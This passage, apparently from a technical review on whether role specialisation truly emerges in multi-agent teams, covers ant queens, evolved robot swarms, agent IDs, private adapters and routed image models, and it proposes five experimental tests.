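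Their explanation is that individuals vary in how sensitive they are to signs that a task needs doing. Suppose one queen starts to dig when three grains of soil block the entrance, and the other starts at five (the numbers are invented). The first queen always clears the soil before it reaches five grains, so the second never digs and has time for other work. In some models, doing a task also lowers an ant's threshold for it, so a small initial difference grows. Private adapters can magnify chance differences in a similar way.

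The queens had no history of teamwork, so natural selection is unlikely to have prepared them for these roles. However, the threshold explanation is incomplete, as the later paper *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor* (Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2021) argues.

### Robots with identical controllers

Evolved robot teams provide the best support for the strict position. *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms* (Ferrante, Turgut and colleagues, 2015) used simulated evolution to find rules for teams of four robots. All robots in a team had the same rules, which is equivalent to full parameter sharing without IDs.

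The robots had to bring items from the top of a slope to a nest at the bottom. They climbed at no more than a tenth of their speed on flat ground, but an item dropped on the slope slid down into a pile near the bottom. A team could therefore save time if some robots stayed at the top and dropped items while others carried them from the pile to the nest. Some leafcutter ants harvest trees this way.

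Ferrante and colleagues first programmed the roles by hand and tried every mix of droppers, collectors and generalists, which did the whole task themselves. On the slope, two droppers and two collectors were best, averaging 144 items in 5,000 seconds. On flat ground, four generalists were best, with 120.

They then removed the ready-made jobs. The new rules could combine only simple behaviours, such as moving towards a light, wandering, and picking up or dropping an item. Robots could also sense which area they were in and whether they were carrying anything. Selection depended only on how many items the whole team brought home.

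After 2,000 generations, teams in 13 of 22 runs moved most of their items using more than one robot per item. The best team averaged 135 items, which was not significantly different from the best hand-written mix. In the same experiment on flat ground, no team evolved this division of labour. A group score can therefore be enough to produce such a division among identical agents, provided the environment makes it worthwhile.

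The robots divided the work but did not become lasting specialists. In a typical trial, all four first climbed the slope. After 500 to 1,000 seconds, two were dropping items and two were collecting them. Robots changed jobs as the pile grew or shrank, because a robot that came across items on its way up carried them home instead of climbing further. The Marines in ROMA also changed jobs as their circumstances changed.

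Some of the other nine runs got stuck with generalists. Ferrante and colleagues found that a good division of labor was much easier to reach when the jobs already existed as building blocks. The menu in Cleanup may have helped for the same reason.

Other robots with identical controllers have kept their roles for longer. Quinn, Smith and colleagues (2003) evolved a controller for three real robots that had to move in formation using only infrared sensors. The robots started in random positions, lined up and kept distinct roles. The leader drove backwards so that it could sense the robot behind it.

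A shared controller of this kind has to include the behaviour for every job and a way to decide which robot does which. Tuci and Trianni, in *On the Evolution of Homogeneous Multi-Robot Teams*, describe this as combining role execution with role allocation. Separate controllers do not need both. Quinn and colleagues note that a designer who fixes the roles in advance can tailor each robot to its job.

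However, a fixed specialist can be in the wrong place when the team needs it. *Coevolution of the Asymmetric Morphology and the Behaviour of Simple Predator Agents* gives this as a reason for using eight identical predators. Whichever is closest to the prey becomes the "driver", and any of them can take over the role. Baldassarre, Nolfi and Parisi, in *Evolving mobile robots able to display collective behaviour*, call such roles "situated specialization".

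Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, likewise point out that genetically identical agents can behave differently, for example because they start in different conditions or learn different things. They chose tasks in which specialists had no advantage, so their experiments are not evidence of a division of labour. In the tasks that required cooperation, teams of identical robots did best.

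In *Teamwork in Self-Organized Robot Colonies*, Nouyan, Groß and colleagues conclude from experiments with up to twelve identical robots that teamwork requires no differences between individuals. Identical robots still stand in different places and encounter different things, which can break the symmetry between them, so this conclusion need not contradict the view that something must break it.

### An ID that permits roles

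An agent ID is a borderline case because the designer adds it to let agents differ but does not specify how. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yamaguchi, 2025) includes one "to permit spontaneous role differentiation despite parameter sharing". It is also one of the few studies to remove the ID and examine how training changes.

Between 2 and 288 agents had to reach a single goal on a square grid. Each agent earned a reward of 1 on arrival and lost 0.005 per step. An episode counted as a success if every agent arrived. When agents had IDs, teams succeeded on small, uncrowded grids and failed on large or crowded ones. Between these extremes, coordination was fragile and repeatedly formed and broke down.

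Without IDs, the success rate no longer depended on crowding, and the three regimes disappeared. Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between agents cause the whole pattern.

Yamaguchi did not measure roles, so the experiment does not show that the IDs produced them. All the agents had the same destination, which left little to divide except perhaps the order of arrival. A direct test would have swapped the IDs of two trained agents, or compared the actions of agents with different IDs in the same situation.

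The explanation for the change is also doubtful. Yamaguchi attributes instability to "kernel drift", the change in an agent's environment as its teammates learn, and infers that the drift disappears without IDs because all agents then face the same environment. But their shared policy still changes during training, so the environment does too. The gradient results are also inconsistent, since the main text describes their variance without IDs as low and flat, while the appendix describes much larger gradients and a steep rise in variance.

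Giving agents IDs is still compatible with all three meanings of "emergent", because an ID is an arbitrary label that breaks the symmetry between agents without assigning them roles or rewarding them for differing. In the toy games of Tessera and colleagues, agents with IDs mostly continued to act alike, so being able to act differently does not guarantee that agents will.

An agent's ID is a less arbitrary label if it always goes with the same starting position, as on the original StarCraft maps. A designer can prevent this by shuffling the IDs before each episode.

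### How private adapters drift apart

Private adapters can separate agents without a label. *MELD* (2026), which describes a team of language-model agents for scientific research, works out the first training step for agents that all start with the same weights. If Gᵢ is the direction in which agent i's experience pushes the model's weights, the changes are

private adapter: ΔWᵢ = ηγ²GᵢP

shared adapter: ΔW = ηγ²ḠP

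Here Ḡ is the average of all the agents' Gᵢ, η is the step size, γ scales the adapter, and P is a matrix that depends only on the common starting weights. If the Gᵢ of a future cleaner and a future eater are exact opposites, Ḡ is zero and a shared adapter does not move, while private adapters move apart. If the two Gᵢ are equal, private adapters stay identical. Separate weights therefore let agents diverge only when their experiences differ.

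*MELD* calls this result "private-adapter specialization", but the result concerns a single weight update and does not show that the agents' behaviour has specialised.

In Cleanup, the adapters started with different weights. Mao and Perrault explain that the random seed sets these initial weights, which determine "which agent drifts toward which role". The seed also affects which actions the agents try. On this account, the designer made a division of roles possible, and chance decided which agents cleaned.

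### Equal work without specialisation

A team can share its work evenly without specialising. Davtyan and colleagues distinguished even sharing from specialisation in an experiment with image models. They trained four copies of one model to predict hidden parts of images, using an unlabelled mixture of six kinds of images, including faces, flowers and aerial photographs. A router decided which model trained on which image without being given the image's category.

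If e is the model that does best on an image and y is the image's category, the two measures are

specialisation = I(e; y) / min(H(e), H(y))

utilisation = H(e) / log K

where I is mutual information, H is entropy and K is the number of models. Suppose three models each do best on two categories and the fourth is never best. Specialisation is then 1, since the category always predicts the best model, but utilisation is only log 3 / log 4 = 0.79.

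The table gives the results for four models. The last two columns give the prediction scores when each image goes to the model with the lowest or highest error on it.

| How images reach the models | Specialisation | Utilisation | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single model receives all of them | – | – | 0.653 | 0.653 |
| At random | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.650 | 0.634 |
| By clusters computed in advance | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.678 | 0.535 |
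| Through one learned router | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.678 | 0.533 |
| Through a learned router for each model | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.672 | 0.546 |
| Through a router for each model, with models helping each other | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.668 | 0.568 |

Random assignment divided the work equally but produced no specialisation, and the population did slightly worse than a single model. The specialised populations did better, so the gain did not come simply from having four models. Sending an image to the wrong specialist also hurt performance, so the models were not interchangeable.

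The division still needed help from the designers, who gave all the learned routers a small penalty for using the models unequally. When Davtyan and colleagues removed this penalty from the version in which models help each other, one model became the best on 90% of images within four passes through the data, and specialisation fell to 0.08.

On the strict view, the balancing penalty counts against emergence. But the random control received equally balanced work and did not specialise. The penalty therefore explains why all the models had work, while the match between models and kinds of images came from learning. Most reports of emergent roles do not separate the designer's contribution from the effect of learning this clearly.

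These were image models trained by prediction, and only their routers used reinforcement learning. The result therefore does not show that agents with a team reward would divide their work as readily, but the same control could work for them.

### Five tests

Several experiments can help to decide between the positions:

1. **Remove the added incentive.** If the division disappears when agents train without the bonus or role loss, the task reward was not enough. Switching the incentive off late in training instead tests whether the task can sustain roles that already exist.
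2. **Swap the agents.** If two agents exchange jobs midway or one receives a copy of the other's policy, a team of specialists should do worse.
3. **Run an agent alone.** An agent that can do the whole task by itself is not dependent on its teammates' roles.
4. **Repeat the training with other seeds.** If the same agent always gets the same job, its body, position or label probably determines it. If the jobs move between agents, chance does.
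5. **Compare with equal but unspecialised work.** If a team whose members all do a bit of everything scores as well, specialisation does not explain the score.

The table shows how the cases have done so far. A dash means that there is no clear result.

| Case | No added incentive | Swapped agents | Agent alone | Other seeds | Unspecialised control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SePS | Had none | – | – | Same groups in every run | – |
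| ROMA | Failed | – | – | – | – |
| RODE | Had none | – | – | – | Passed: random action sets were no better than QMIX |
| CDS | Worse with parts of the bonus removed | – | – | – | – |
| DiCo | Failed in the tag game | – | – | – | – |
| HyperMARL | Had none | – | – | – | – |
| Private adapters | Had none | Little loss in NeuroMAS, after further training | Passed in one Overcooked kitchen, failed in the other | – | – |
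| Ferrante and colleagues' robots | Had none | – | – | Divided the work in 13 of 22 runs | Passed on the slope |
| Davtyan and colleagues' image models | Failed without the balancing penalty | Passed | – | Specialised in every run | Passed |

Removing an incentive tests whether roles are emergent in the strict sense, while swapping agents or running one alone tests whether they are specialised. Roles can be emergent without being specialised, and specialised without being emergent. Ferrante and colleagues' robots, for example, divided their work without a bonus but kept changing jobs. A bonus could in principle produce permanent specialists that the task reward alone would not.

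SePS produced the same groups in every run because they followed differences built into the task, so repeated results are not necessarily evidence of emergence. For agents that start out identical, better evidence would be the same roles appearing across seeds but with different agents filling them.

Cleanup is a good candidate for the missing tests because its agents have equal abilities and no diversity bonus. Swapping a cleaner's and an eater's adapters before an episode would reveal little, so it would be better to give all three cleaners copies of an eater's adapter. If the agents are true specialists, the river should then fill with dirt and the apples stop growing.

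An unspecialised control would be a team whose members take turns cleaning and eating. If it harvested as many apples as the specialised team, the division of roles would be real but would not explain the high score. The team that wrote out its own actions had no lasting roles and still did fairly well, but it harvested fewer apples than the team with the menu.
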